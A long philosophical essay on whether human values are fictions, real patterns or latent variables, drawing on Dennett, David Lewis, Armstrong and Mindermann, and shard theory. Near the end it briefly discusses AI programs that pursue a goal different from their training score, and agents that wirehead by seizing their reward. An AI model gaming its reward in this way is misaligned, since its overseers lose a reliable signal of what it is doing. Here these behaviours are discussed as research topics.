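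One might reply that the bars are only dots, whereas a squirgle is supposed to be an object with a back, a front and a scratch, and no collection of lights on a screen has a back. This is a fair point about squirgles, but gliders in the Game of Life are different. No cell there moves, but a group of five cells keeps reappearing one step further along the diagonal, and people who watch it talk of a glider crossing the screen. According to Dennett, they can use gliders to predict what will happen, or even to build a working computer. A glider is just a pattern of cells, so the cells don't depict it the way the lights depict a squirgle.

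If "she values honesty" only summarises the pattern in her rewards, her values are like gliders, and "fictional" is the wrong word. If her rewards represent something beyond themselves, her values are more like squirgles. We can't use compression to tell which is true, because gliders and squirgles both shorten the description.

### How real is a real pattern?

It would be premature to conclude that values are simply real. Dennett has used both "fiction" and "real" for the centre of gravity. He called it a "theorist's fiction" in his paper on the self, but in *Real Patterns* he was amused that critics had attacked his comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity from opposite sides. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are only useful simplifications, while Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real.

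Dennett's answer was that centres of gravity are abstract objects, and that abstract objects are easy to define. He defined "Dennett's lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity and no less real metaphysically, but it is useless. If we call centres of gravity real but not the lost sock centre, that is because centres of gravity help us describe real forces. By this standard, someone's values deserve the word "real" if they similarly help us describe that person's rewards, whereas a valuation made up to fit one day's moods does not.

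At the end of the paper, Dennett declined to say whether his view was a kind of realism, because he thought the view was clearer than the labels. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) says it remains unclear how far he is committed to realism, and proposes testing instead how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short computer program should be able to do this. For values, the program would presumably take a description of someone's brain and output their valuation. Nobody can write such a program today, but that reflects the limits of current neuroscience more than anything about values.

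Dennett made a second set of pictures, in which the pattern arose differently. He scattered the dots so that they were thickest around five evenly spaced lines, then repeatedly chose a small strip at random and gave all its dots the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although the program contained no rule for bars. He used these pictures to argue against Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if there are matching structures in the brain. Dennett thought that the order we see in people's beliefs could instead be the combined effect of many small processes.

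A brain might store a single valuation and add some noise, or many separate reflexes might produce rewards that look roughly as though they came from one. Values would be a real pattern in both cases, but they would match a structure in the brain only in the first. Calling them fictions therefore assumes the second case, while calling them patterns is accurate in either.

"Real" can mislead too, because it suggests that there is only one right description. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman, Ella, and bet on what she will do. They attribute different beliefs and desires to her. Both do well over the years, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will take her own life. If she does, and Brown predicted it, Jones can put his mistake down to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett concludes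 that two different patterns could be equally real, with no deeper fact to settle which gives Ella's true beliefs. He still thinks we should reject interpretations that need absurd excuses.

This problem arises in science as well as in the study of minds. McAllister, a philosopher of science, observes that scientific data contain many patterns and asks how one could tell which are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. If a person's rewards compress about equally well in two ways, both valuations are real by Dennett's criterion. This is a good reason to be careful about calling values "real", but it doesn't support calling them "fictional".

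### A match with what?

A reader of the Harry Potter essay thought its title didn't match its argument. They distinguished three things that could be true of a concept someone holds.

- It matches something in the physical world, as a good street map matches the streets.
- It matches something in some domain, which may be the physical world but could also be mathematics or the official Harry Potter stories.
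- It helps the person to predict what they will soon sense, including sensations from inside the body, much better than chance would.

Anything that satisfies one of these descriptions should, with a few exceptions, also satisfy those below it. The reader was less sure whether a concept could be useful for prediction without matching anything. If somebody invents an imaginary world, half forgets it and keeps changing their mind about it, it is hard to say whether that world is a domain their ideas could match.

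The reader objected that *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* shows only that values are useful for prediction. The comparison with Harry suggests a stronger claim, that there is some domain that beliefs about values can match, and the word "real" suggests the strongest, that values are part of the physical world. The reader also remarked that a concept that predicts well seems to its user to match something, whether or not it does. If so, people would talk about discovering their values even if there were nothing to discover, so their talking this way is weaker evidence that there is something to discover.

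The complaint seems largely right. The word "real" does little harm, because few people will take a title that mentions Harry Potter to mean that values are physical objects. The suggestion about a domain is more serious. Two fans who disagree about Harry can often settle the matter by checking the same book. For values, the only possible equivalent of the book is a record of the person's rewards, which nobody has kept.

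The reply in the discussion distinguished the three cases by uncertainty. In the first, perfect knowledge of the physical world would remove all our uncertainty about a variable. In the second, perfect knowledge of some other domain would. In the third, some uncertainty would remain whatever we observed. The reply argued that people reason perfectly well with variables of the third kind, such as the temperature of a gas, and that we can always turn these into the second kind by imagining a world in which the variable is visible. For values, we could imagine a computer program that generates a person's rewards from a line setting how much the person values music. In that imaginary world, we would only have to read the line to know how much they value it.

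This reply defends the concept as useful, but it doesn't justify the word "fiction". If any latent variable can be regarded as part of a fiction, then values are fictional only in the sense that temperature is, and nobody thinks of a temperature reading as part of a story. The reply also changes the question slightly. The reader's third category covered everything that helps with prediction, including streets, while the reply's category covered only things that no amount of observation could settle. So the argument still shows that values are useful for prediction, and the comparison with Harry still suggests something more.

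### Characters and their authors

Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the name "Harry Potter" refers to nothing in the world. Several philosophers disagree. Saul Kripke, in lectures he gave in 1973, held that fictional characters exist, not as people but as abstract objects. They exist because people write and tell stories, as a nation exists because of what its people do. Peter van Inwagen argued in 1977 that some of the true things literary critics say commit them to the existence of characters, for example that some characters in nineteenth-century novels are described in more detail than any character in an eighteenth-century novel. His argument doesn't depend on whether authors create their characters. Amie Thomasson, in *Fiction and Metaphysics* (1999), developed the view that authors do create them, and that characters are abstract artefacts, like laws and symphonies.

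On this view, Harry Potter is a wizard with a scar on his forehead only in the stories, but it is true outside them that Rowling invented him and that he appears in seven novels. He has no scar outside the stories because he is an abstract object, and abstract objects don't have bodies. So Harry can be fictional and still exist, just as a law exists even though nobody can weigh it. If values are like Harry in this respect, they exist too, as abstract objects.

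But an artefact needs a maker, and it isn't clear who made a person's values. A commenter on the Harry Potter essay searched it for the word "author" and was surprised not to find it. The commenter argued that Harry's presence in so many books and films makes no sense unless somebody wrote him. The commenter suggested that the nearest thing to an author of human rewards is the nervous system, whose design comes mainly from the genome, and that the genome's design comes from evolution. The commenter also wondered whether Wentworth and Lorell had avoided the subject because they disliked its implications.

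The authors replied that the Harry in Rowling's head and the Harry in the books can differ. The difference is probably small for a novel and much larger for evolution, which shaped rewards indirectly, through genes and then brains. They use "human values" to mean what the reward signals depict, not what evolution "intended". To take an example of our own, evolution presumably gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet things contained energy. Someone who enjoys sweetener in their tea, knowing that it contains none, isn't mistaken about what they like.

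This is a good answer to the question of whose version counts. It resembles a familiar position about novels, that the text matters rather than the author's plans. Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a wound in the shoulder in one book and in the leg in another. He may well have meant only one wound, but a reader interpreting the stories has to deal with both.

It is less clear that the answer explains how reward signals could depict anything. A cloud may look exactly like a swan without being a picture of one or telling a fictional swan's story. According to teleosemantics, a well-known theory in philosophy, a symbol gets its meaning from what it was for, and in nature this goes back to evolution. That would give reward signals a meaning, but it would be the meaning that Wentworth and Lorell reject. They reply that this is a shortcoming of the theory, and propose that a thing's purpose is whichever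 one gives the most compact description of the thing as optimised for a purpose. A signal could then have a meaning without an author, but only because compression again determines the meaning. The comparison with a novel adds nothing to this explanation, and values differ from Harry in having no author.

The same commenter offered a test case without an obvious author, the Lorenz attractor, a butterfly-shaped figure that appears when one plots the solutions of three simple equations for a moving fluid. The commenter asked whether it is a thing, and whether it is a thing like Harry Potter. The reply, which its writer described as off the cuff, was that it is a thing, but that unlike Harry it represents some real systems, since people have probably built electrical circuits that follow the equations. On this answer, an abstract object isn't fictional if something physical behaves as it describes.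 A person whose rewards fit a consistent valuation does behave as that valuation describes, so by this test, the better the compression works, the less reason there is to call values fictional.

### Latent variable or pattern?

Another commenter on the essay had once been attracted to the same idea but had given it up as unproductive. The commenter wrote that fictionalism is fun in the way that many kinds of nihilism are fun. In the commenter's view, it isn't directly false, but it confuses people because many of them are unsure how anything about a fiction can be true. The commenter preferred to say that a person is a "mesaoptimizer" relative to the brain's reward system. That term is likely to confuse people too. It comes from machine learning and means a system that one optimisation process produced and that now pursues goals of its own.

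The complaint is still fair, as one exchange in the discussion shows. A reader agreed with what they took to be the essay's main claim, that values are stories we make up afterwards to explain our behaviour. The reply was that the essay makes no such claim. Values in the essay's sense summarise rewards, not behaviour, and they play a part in decisions before anyone acts. The mistake was easy to make, because "fiction" suggests to many of us a story told afterwards. The word also suggests that we could rewrite our values at will, as a novelist can rewrite characters, but that is not part of Wentworth and Lorell's view.

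"Latent variable" avoids most of these problems. Doctors infer an infection from a fever, and psychologists infer a general ability from scores on many different tests, and either inference can be wrong. The infection is a physical thing, while psychologists still argue about the ability. Calling something a latent variable leaves open what it is and whether it exists at all, which suits what we currently know about values. "Pattern" is a friendlier word, and it fits well with *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, which argues that people build their models of the world by extracting real patterns from what they sense. But a pattern in someone's rewards sounds like just the rewards, and Wentworth and Lorell insist that values and rewards are different.

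Neither term means quite the same as "fictional", which implies that values don't correspond to anything physical. If we replace "fiction" with "latent variable" in the seven steps of the argument, we lose only the sixth, that nothing else in the world corresponds to a person's values, and the seventh doesn't depend on it. So "latent variable" is the better term for stating the theory, but Harry Potter is still a good example for explaining to a newcomer how someone can be wrong about a thing that nobody could ever point to.

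## Is there a correct answer about what someone values?

Conan Doyle gave Sherlock Holmes an address, 221b Baker Street, but never mentioned his blood type, so there is no answer to whether he is type O. If values are fictions like Holmes, some questions about them may also have no answer, however long a person reflects. This hardly matters if the questions are about whether someone slightly prefers plums to pears, but it matters more if they include whether an addict values the drug, or whether a person cares about the world or only about their experience of it.

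### Gaps in a story

"Sherlock Holmes is a detective" becomes true if we put "according to the stories" in front of it. But we still have to explain what makes the longer sentence true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) points out. The most influential explanation, in David Lewis's *Truth in Fiction* (1978), uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. In some of these worlds, Holmes is real and a doctor called Watson published truthful memoirs about him. On the simplest version of Lewis's account, a sentence is true in the Holmes stories if it is true in every world where someone tells those stories as known fact.

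The words "as known fact" deal with an objection from Saul Kripke. By coincidence, a real detective might have done everything that Holmes does in the books. Conan Doyle would still have been writing fiction, so our world would not be one where someone tells the stories as known fact, and we couldn't find out Holmes's blood type by testing that detective.

García-Carpintero explains in *Truth in Fiction Reprised* that the simplest version makes too little true. In the stories, it surely takes Holmes longer to walk from Baker Street to Waterloo than to Paddington. Conan Doyle didn't need to say so, because London is laid out that way. But in some possible worlds Watson's memoirs are true and the stations are elsewhere, so the simplest version doesn't count this as true in the stories. Lewis therefore suggested considering only the worlds most like ours among those where someone tells the story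 as known fact. *Elusive Fictional Truth* expresses this as a conditional: something is true in a story if it would be the case were someone telling the story as known fact.

Lewis also offered an alternative, which fills in a story's background from what its original community believed about the world instead of from the world as it is. Suppose people who think the earth is flat tell a tale about a sailor who heads west for a year. The sailor is going round a globe if we fill in the background from our world, but getting closer to the edge if we fill it in from the community's beliefs. According to García-Carpintero, Lewis did not commit to one version because he thought each captured how some people talk about fiction.

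This account explains gaps in stories. Holmes has a blood type in every relevant world, but it is A in some and O in others. So neither "Holmes is type A" nor "Holmes is not type A" is true in the stories, but "Holmes has a blood type" is, because it is true in all of those worlds.

Futility Closet's *A Glass Darkly* (2020) describes a better example. A bookseller offers Watson *British Birds*, *Catullus* and *The Holy War*, and says that five volumes would fill a gap on Watson's shelf. S. Tupper Bigelow pointed out that three titles can make five volumes only if two of them have two volumes each or one has three. On Lewis's account, it is true in the story that one of these is the case, but there is no answer to which one.

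Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss Lewis, but we can adapt his method to their theory. Where he uses the worlds that fit a story, we can use the valuations that give about equally compact descriptions of a woman's reward signals. If all of them rank her daughter above her job, it is correct to say that she values her daughter more. If some rank music above gardening and others do the reverse, there is no correct answer about which she values more. The more these valuations disagree, the fewer such questions have a correct answer.

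Stories can also contradict themselves, as Conan Doyle's did about whether Watson's war wound was in his shoulder or his leg. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), Lewis divides such a story into fragments that are each consistent. He had earlier proposed that a sentence is true in the whole story only if it is true in every fragment, which would leave Watson with a wound in no particular place. He now prefers to require truth in at least one fragment. It is then true that Watson was wounded in the shoulder and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not true that he was wounded in both, since he had only one wound.

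Lewis's later method helps in thinking about ambivalence. Someone may have many rewards that suggest they value a settled home and many others that suggest they value a life on the road. The method implies that they value each, but not that they value the combination, which may be impossible. That seems to describe most ambivalent people better than saying they value neither.

### A fault or a value?

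A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's first essay raised a more serious problem. Suppose you love singing, but you fall ill and singing feels meaningless. You would probably conclude that the illness had disturbed your reward signals, and that you still valued singing as much as ever. But you could also say that you value singing while healthy, in which case nothing is wrong with your signals. The reader thought that any odd reward could be interpreted either as a fault or as part of what the person values. If two people disagreed about which it was, no evidence could settle the disagreement.

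The comparison with a half-blue television screen doesn't help here. The reader argued that if no real object lies behind the picture, we could just as well treat the blue half as part of what we are trying to predict, rather than as a fault in the television.

The shortest description of a person has to include the effect of an illness somewhere, but compression can't decide whether that effect is part of their values or a fault. Suppose an illness makes music, food and friendship all feel meaningless to you. Instead of adding "while healthy" to each value separately, we can either describe a single fault or say once that you value all these things only while healthy. If it takes 40 bits to list your values and 15 bits to describe what illness does to your rewards, the total is 55 bits on either reading.

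The choice between these readings can matter in practice. Suppose a friend is wondering whether to take you to choir practice while you are ill. If the illness only stops you from feeling the value of singing, the evening may be worthwhile even though you won't enjoy it. If you value singing only while healthy, you might as well stay home.

The reader's other main example was the experience machine, a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The machine would give you any experiences you liked while your body floated in a tank. Some people are horrified by the idea, because they want to have friends and not just the impression of having them. Others say they would be happy to plug in, provided they didn't remember doing so, because it would feel exactly like living in a wonderful world.

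Suppose the thought of the machine fills someone with dread. The dread may show that they value contact with reality, or only that they have an automatic aversion to tanks and wires, which they should discount as the diner discounted the disgust at insects. Trying the machine wouldn't settle the question, because their experiences inside would be just as pleasant either way, and they wouldn't know they were in a machine.

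The reader believed that people often disagree about values in this way, for example about whether someone who enjoys pornography is expressing a value or responding to a stimulus that exploits their reward system. But the reader also noticed a possible weakness in the argument. How people interpret their odd rewards probably depends on their other values, such as curiosity or a dislike of being deceived, which also come from their rewards. The rest of a person's reward record might therefore support one interpretation over the other.

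This must sometimes be true. If someone has always hated comforting lies, that counts in favour of reading their dread of the machine as a value. But the hatred of lies might itself be a reflex left over from one humiliating deception at school. Looking at more rewards gives us more to interpret, so at some point we have to take some of them at face value.

### "I love this drug"

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell treat the rush from a drug as a fairly clear case of a misleading reward. Steven Byrnes disagreed in the comments, pointing out that some users say they love the drug, while others say it hijacks their reward system and gives them an urge to take it.

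Byrnes explains the difference by separating how the drug feels from how it feels to think of oneself pursuing it. An enthusiastic user and a reluctant user can get the same rush. The enthusiast likes the thought of herself pursuing the drug, so she says she wants it and plans how to get more. The reluctant user dislikes the thought of himself pursuing it, so he experiences his craving as an intrusion and doesn't make such plans.

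On Wentworth and Lorell's account, the reluctant user seems to have recognised that the drug is not what he really wants. Byrnes thinks this may have the causation backwards. For example, the thought of himself pursuing the drug might put him off for social reasons, and he regards the craving as something outside himself because that thought puts him off. He need not have noticed anything about the drug that the enthusiast has missed.

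Byrnes's other example is an allergy pill that makes you more and more tired. At first you see the tiredness as an obstacle to finishing your work. Later you give up on the work and your New Year's resolutions, and decide you just want to go to sleep. The pill makes you tired throughout, but at some point you stop treating the tiredness as interference and start treating sleep as what you want, at least for now.

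One author replied that this was mostly compatible with their theory. If the drug and the thought of oneself pursuing it produce different rewards, the brain will estimate a different value for each. This reasonably accommodates Byrnes's observation, but it doesn't really answer his objection. The essay had called the rush unreliable evidence, whereas the reply treats both the rush and the distaste as evidence about values and gives no reason to trust the distaste more. The enthusiast could say that the real fault is the reluctant user's distaste, which came from a strict upbringing, and that the user would love the drug if he could get over it.

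We might still have good reasons to side with the reluctant user. The drug may ruin his health and friendships, and he may have plenty of rewards that show he values both. But these are reasons to think that he values other things more than the drug, not that he doesn't value the drug at all.

### The temperature of a gas

Wentworth answered the reader's objection by saying that this kind of uncertainty is perfectly ordinary. His example was the temperature of an ideal gas, a simple model in which the particles don't affect one another except when they collide. In this model the velocity of a particle in any given direction follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the variance of the curve, which measures its spread, is proportional to the temperature *T*. If we choose units in which the variance equals *T*, and measure *N* velocities *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ, then a good estimate is

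*T* ≈ (*v*₁² + *v*₂² + … + *v*ₙ²) / *N*.

The typical error in this estimate, as a fraction of *T*, is about √(2/*N*), or 10 per cent with 200 measurements. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each with a velocity in three directions, so if we could measure them all, the error would fall to about five parts in a trillion.

Even after measuring the velocity of every particle, we would still be slightly uncertain about the temperature, because the same velocities could have come from a very slightly higher or lower one. The final estimate also depends on a prior, meaning the probability we gave to each temperature before measuring anything. Two people with different priors would therefore reach very slightly different estimates from the same complete measurements, but nobody concludes from this that temperature is a useless concept.

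Wentworth thinks people who disagree about the experience machine may have different rewards, which would explain the disagreement. If they have the same rewards and still disagree, their priors must differ, and those priors are presumably built into their brains in some way.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a variable must be fully determined by observation to be meaningful. But the disputes about values are much larger than the uncertainty about temperature. Every extra particle improves our estimate of the temperature because the errors average out, while extra rewards don't help us choose between the two readings if both predict them equally well.

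A simple model shows how large the disagreement can be. Suppose that a certain activity always gives someone a reward of 4 on some scale, and that this reward is the sum of how much they value the activity, *v*, and the contribution of some fault, *f*:

*v* + *f* = 4.

Before they know about the reward, two observers both expect *v* to be about 0, give or take 1. They also expect *f* to be about 0, but a trusting observer expects faults to be small, give or take a third, while a suspicious observer expects them to be large, give or take 3. If these expectations are bell curves, and *σ* is the typical size of a fault, the best estimate of *v* is

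4 / (1 + *σ*²).

The trusting observer thinks the reward is nearly all value and estimates 3.6, while the suspicious observer thinks it is nearly all fault and estimates 0.4. Neither estimate would change if they measured the same reward a million more times.

Independent evidence about faults would help, but it is hard to say what it would be. An engineer can show that a television is broken because we already agree on what a working television does. A neuroscientist could show that a drug causes a rush by acting directly on certain cells, but the pleasure of seeing an old friend also has a cause in the brain, and we don't call it a fault. Knowing what caused a reward doesn't show that it is a fault unless we also agree on which causes count as faults.

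Priors therefore matter much more in estimating values than in estimating temperature. They resemble the background beliefs in Lewis's theory of fiction, which we use to fill in what the storyteller left out. The same tale puts the sailor on a globe or near the edge of a flat earth, depending on which beliefs we use.

### Three explanations of a cup of tea

There is a mathematical version of this problem in work on programs that try to infer what people want by watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of two parts. One is a reward function *R*, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Despite its name, it represents what the person wants, so it is closer to "values" in our sense than to the brain's reward signals. The other part is a planner *p*,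 which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. If *π* is the person's behaviour, then

*p*(*R*) = *π*.

An observer who sees only *π* has to work out both *p* and *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so there is nothing more to learn by watching. But many different pairs of *p* and *R* produce the same behaviour. Here are three explanations for why a woman might always choose tea over coffee.

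| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What she drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: chooses the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: chooses the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Indifferent: chooses tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

If a woman drinks tea, she may like tea and always get what she wants, dislike it and always get what she doesn't want, or choose without regard to what she wants. The third explanation fits any reward function, including one on which she longs for coffee. So without some assumption about how people plan, we can't infer anything about what they want from their behaviour.

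Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle what someone values, though scientists routinely choose this way among the infinitely many theories that fit any set of data. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

They argue that any pair that explains a person's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each explanation in the table is also only slightly more complicated than the behaviour. If we have a program that outputs everything the woman does, we can add a few lines that define a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The anti-rational explanation adds only two minus signs to this, and the indifferent one just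 needs a planner that runs the original program and ignores the reward. All three are therefore close to the simplest possible explanation.

We would not accept any of the three explanations in the table for a real person, who wants some things and sometimes fails to get them because of bias or poor planning. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable explanation is *more* complicated than these three. It has to specify exactly how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are biases, which the behaviour alone doesn't determine.

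They don't prove this conjecture, and their arguments for it are mostly qualitative. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, since for any explanation, one could design a language that makes it very short. They reply that in any reasonable language the operations they use, such as changing a sign, should be short. This seems right, and it is enough to establish the most striking part of the result, which is that even if we found a person's correct reward function, simplicity would give us almost no reason to prefer it to its exact opposite.

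### From behaviour to reward

Wentworth and Lorell compress reward signals, not behaviour, so the result doesn't apply directly to their theory, but we can construct a very similar problem. In their theory, a person's values are supposed to explain the reward signals, just as wants are supposed to explain behaviour. Some rule must connect values to signals, and it could be faithful, reverse everything, or ignore the values altogether. If we put no limits on the rule, the same mathematics applies and simplicity doesn't help.

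Armstrong and Mindermann borrow part of their argument from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues on agents that observe a corrupted version of their reward. If the corruption can take any form, then whatever the agent does, there is some possible true reward function on which it loses at least half as much as it could lose. So observing reward instead of behaviour does not by itself avoid the difficulty.

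Wentworth and Lorell avoid much of this problem by assuming that a positive reward signal is normally evidence that the person values something. On this assumption, a father's joy when his daughter visits can't show that he hates her, which rules out the reversed reading. The reading on which values play no part also poses little difficulty for them. If a short program reproduces the father's rewards, it must contain something equivalent to a high value for his daughter, and Wentworth and Lorell would say that this is what his values are.

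The remaining dispute is whether any of the father's rewards are misleading evidence of what he values. On one reading none are, and he values everything that rewards him, including whisky and flattery. This is like the rational explanation of the tea drinker, who never makes a mistake because we have defined her wants to fit whatever she does. On other readings some of his rewards are misleading, but the assumption that reward is *normally* evidence of value isn't enough to identify which ones.

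Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this sort "normative assumptions", and argue that people must share many of them. We constantly judge what other people want and when they are being irrational, and our judgements often agree. For example, when a man hits his thumb with a hammer and screams, we all assume that he dislikes the pain, not that he enjoys it and is expressing it badly. Neither observation nor simplicity could have produced this agreement, so shared assumptions must have.

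These shared assumptions resemble the community's beliefs in Lewis's alternative account of fiction. They fill in what the evidence leaves open, and with them, many questions about what people value have correct answers. For example, the man with the hammer doesn't want a sore thumb, and most parents value their children. It can also be correct that someone has been wrong about their own values for years, if the assumptions and the person's rewards clearly support that conclusion.

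But people don't share all their assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a study in which the order of the questions affected how people assessed their own values. So we can't always find out what someone values by asking them. Where people's assumptions differ, as they seem to over the experience machine, two people could agree about every reward someone has ever had and still disagree about whether that person should plug in, without either being mistaken.

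## If the brain runs on reward, what do values add?

In Wentworth and Lorell's theory, reward is evidence about what a person values. Neuroscientists and computer scientists usually treat it as the signal that trains the brain. If training explains everything people do, their values may be no more than a story they tell about their behavior. It is also hard to see why anyone who could get reward directly, from a drug or an electrode, would bother with anything else.

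### The player and the character

People on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, often discuss a model that compares the mind to a role-playing game. Before play starts, the player chooses a character's strengths and weaknesses, and the character then has only those to work with. In the model, "the player" stands for the mind's learning machinery, which works unconsciously and settles early in life on strategies that have worked. "The character" is everything the person experiences, including likes, loyalties and moral opinions. When a task has a low priority in the player's strategy, the person forgets it, and may sincerely protest that they cared about it.

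On this model, people can be badly wrong about what moves them. One contributor to the forum imagines someone who wants the world to contain as much cheesecake as possible. The person feels unsafe and has unconsciously come to associate cheesecake with safety. They get their wish but feel no better. Wentworth and Lorell could say that this person had a false belief about their values. On the player-and-character model, it is more natural to say that the wish for cheesecake was a strategy for feeling safe.

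That suggests looking for a person's real values in the player, but the same contributor doubted that the player has any. In this contributor's view, it is machinery that adjusts behaviour in response to reward, with no idea of safety or even of its own survival, and saying that it has values is like saying that a neuron values firing. Another participant identified the player with the parts of the brain beneath the cortex, which can react to pain or to a scuttling shape, but not to anything as abstract as fairness. He added that he was a character, and did not particularly care what the player wanted. Someone else objected that a strategy like the one involving cheesecake has to be learned, which happens mostly in the cortex. The objection seems right, and it shows that "the player" is being used for two different things, the source of the rewards and the process that learns from them.

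*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an essay that draws on neuroscience and machine learning, also describes two layers, but with a different upper one. In the lower layer, brain structures called the basal ganglia learn by trial and error from rewards such as food and warmth. The upper layer is the cortex's model of the world, which develops mainly by learning to predict what the person sees, hears and reads. Values such as justice are concepts in this model. People learn them from language and culture, and innate drives influence them only loosely. The essay includes a warning that its claims go well beyond established science and are almost certainly wrong in places.

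The essay's argument relies on basic rewards leaving many choices open. Hunger and cold drive people to find food and warmth, but someone who is already fed and warm gets much less guidance. To decide what to do, they rely on their idea of what they should do, which they learned from the people around them. Commenters objected that the drive for status is as basic as hunger, and that well-fed people feel it too. The author agreed that status is rewarding, but replied that what earns it depends on where one lives. This is a reasonable compromise, since a monk and a banker may both want respect but have to do very different things to get it.

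On the player-and-character model, conscious values serve the machinery underneath. In the essay, the influence runs both ways, because the cortex also affects the rewards from which the brain learns. This is useful when it keeps someone calm while looking at a photograph of a snake, but it complicates the idea that reward is evidence. A reader of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* described a child whose friends all have a puritan work ethic, and who comes to get a pleasant glow from dutiful work. With different parents, the same child might have got it from solving puzzles. If the child's belief that work is good helps to produce the glow, then on Wentworth and Lorell's definition the child really will value work, because the rewards fit that description. So a belief about one's values can help to make itself true, unlike a cartographer's belief about a river.

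Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* takes the more modest view that human values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function, meaning its forecasts of reward. On this view, values are useful for planning, since nobody could plan a career by waiting to see how each day felt. But a forecast of reward doesn't distinguish between ways of getting it, so an accurate forecast would rate an electrode above a lifetime of friendship if the electrode delivered more reward. An estimate of one's values, in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, need not do so. To find out whether values are more than forecasts, we have to look at cases where people could get the reward without the thing they value, or the thing without the reward.

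### A hunger strike

A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* thought Wentworth and Lorell had called the wrong thing fictional. In the commenter's view, the brain is a real system that pursues reward and uses each reward as evidence about where to find more. But it is not very clever, so it creates a conscious narrative about "itself" to help with difficult things such as cooperating with others, finding a mate and planning for the long term. The fiction is therefore "you", and your values are part of it. The narrative is cleverer than the system that produced it, and can lead to very unrewarding behaviour, such as a hunger strike.

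A hunger striker refuses food for weeks while every signal from the body favours eating. But food is not the only reward involved. The striker may feel proud when supporters visit and dread the shame of giving in, and a brain driven only by reward could weigh these against hunger. Similarly, some people find it rewarding to think about studying Swahili but unrewarding to study it, so they keep intending to study and never do. Their apparent conflict between values and reward may be a conflict between two rewards.

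Strikers who starve to death are harder to explain this way, since death ends all reward. One could reply that the brain forecasts badly, or that the pride of holding out one more day always outweighs a death that is still some way off. But if we can always assume a hidden reward big enough to explain what a striker does, no evidence could refute the explanation. To test the explanation, we would have to measure the rewards, and nobody has done this for a hunger striker.

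The commenter also concludes too quickly that the brain pursues reward because reward trains it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner that separates these two claims. In their theory, when someone sees a friend smile, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. This creates what Pope and Turner call a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. Although reward produced this shard, it favours spending time with friends rather than getting reward.

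Similarly, a striker's loyalty to fellow prisoners could have formed over years of rewarding companionship, and could now stop the striker from eating even though eating would be more rewarding. This explanation doesn't require a hidden reward or a narrative that overrules the brain. So a hunger strike is decent evidence that people don't always do whatever brings the most reward, but it doesn't show that a conscious narrative is the reason.

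### People as mesa-optimisers

The same commenter would rather call a person a mesa-optimiser relative to the brain's reward system than call values fictional. In machine learning, training searches for a program that scores well at some task, but the program it finds may have a goal that differs from the score. For example, if the exit is green in every training maze, a program might learn to plan routes to green things, and keep doing so in a maze with a red exit. In the commenter's analogy, reward corresponds to the score and the person to the program.

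This analogy has some advantages over "fiction". Nobody is puzzled about how it can be true that a program has a goal, and it's easy to see from the analogy how a person can want something other than reward. It is also a sensible reminder that your reward system can change your values. Someone considering a job that pays a bonus for every sale might ask what they would come to care about after a few years of those bonuses.

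But "goal" is not much easier to explain than "value". Before the lawyer became a teacher, was the mesa-optimiser's goal to practise law or to teach? Calling it a goal doesn't help us find out, or explain what it would mean for the lawyer to be wrong about it. The term also makes people sound more single-minded than they are. *Computational anatomy of human values* points out that people don't seem to optimise very strongly for anything beyond their basic drives, often don't know what they want, and have values that contradict one another. A collection of shards fits this description better than an optimiser does.

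The commenter saw that something more was needed to explain how people learn about values, and proposed that young children develop a "recognizer". The recognizer separates things that people could value, such as knowledge, love and freedom, from things like heaps of paperclips. It also separates legal changes in values, such as acquiring sexual desires at puberty, from illegal ones, such as becoming addicted to heroin. Most people would probably agree with both verdicts, but we still don't know what makes a change illegal, which is the old problem of telling a fault from a value.

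The proposal makes one distinctive prediction. The commenter thinks that a toddler who somehow understood reward would go straight for it by any available means, because the recognizer would not have developed yet. If the brain treats reward as evidence about values from the start, as Wentworth and Lorell's theory seems to require, the toddler should show some reluctance. No one can run this experiment, but the two views differ in substance because they predict different behavior.

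### Why not seize the reward?

Computer scientists worry about the same behaviour, wireheading, in programs. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of idealised learners, calls wireheading almost by definition rational for an agent whose only goal is reward.

Wentworth and Lorell think that people can avoid wireheading because they have beliefs about their values. But Everitt and Hutter (2016) worked out the details for an idealised learner with such beliefs in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, and found that the beliefs are not enough to prevent it.

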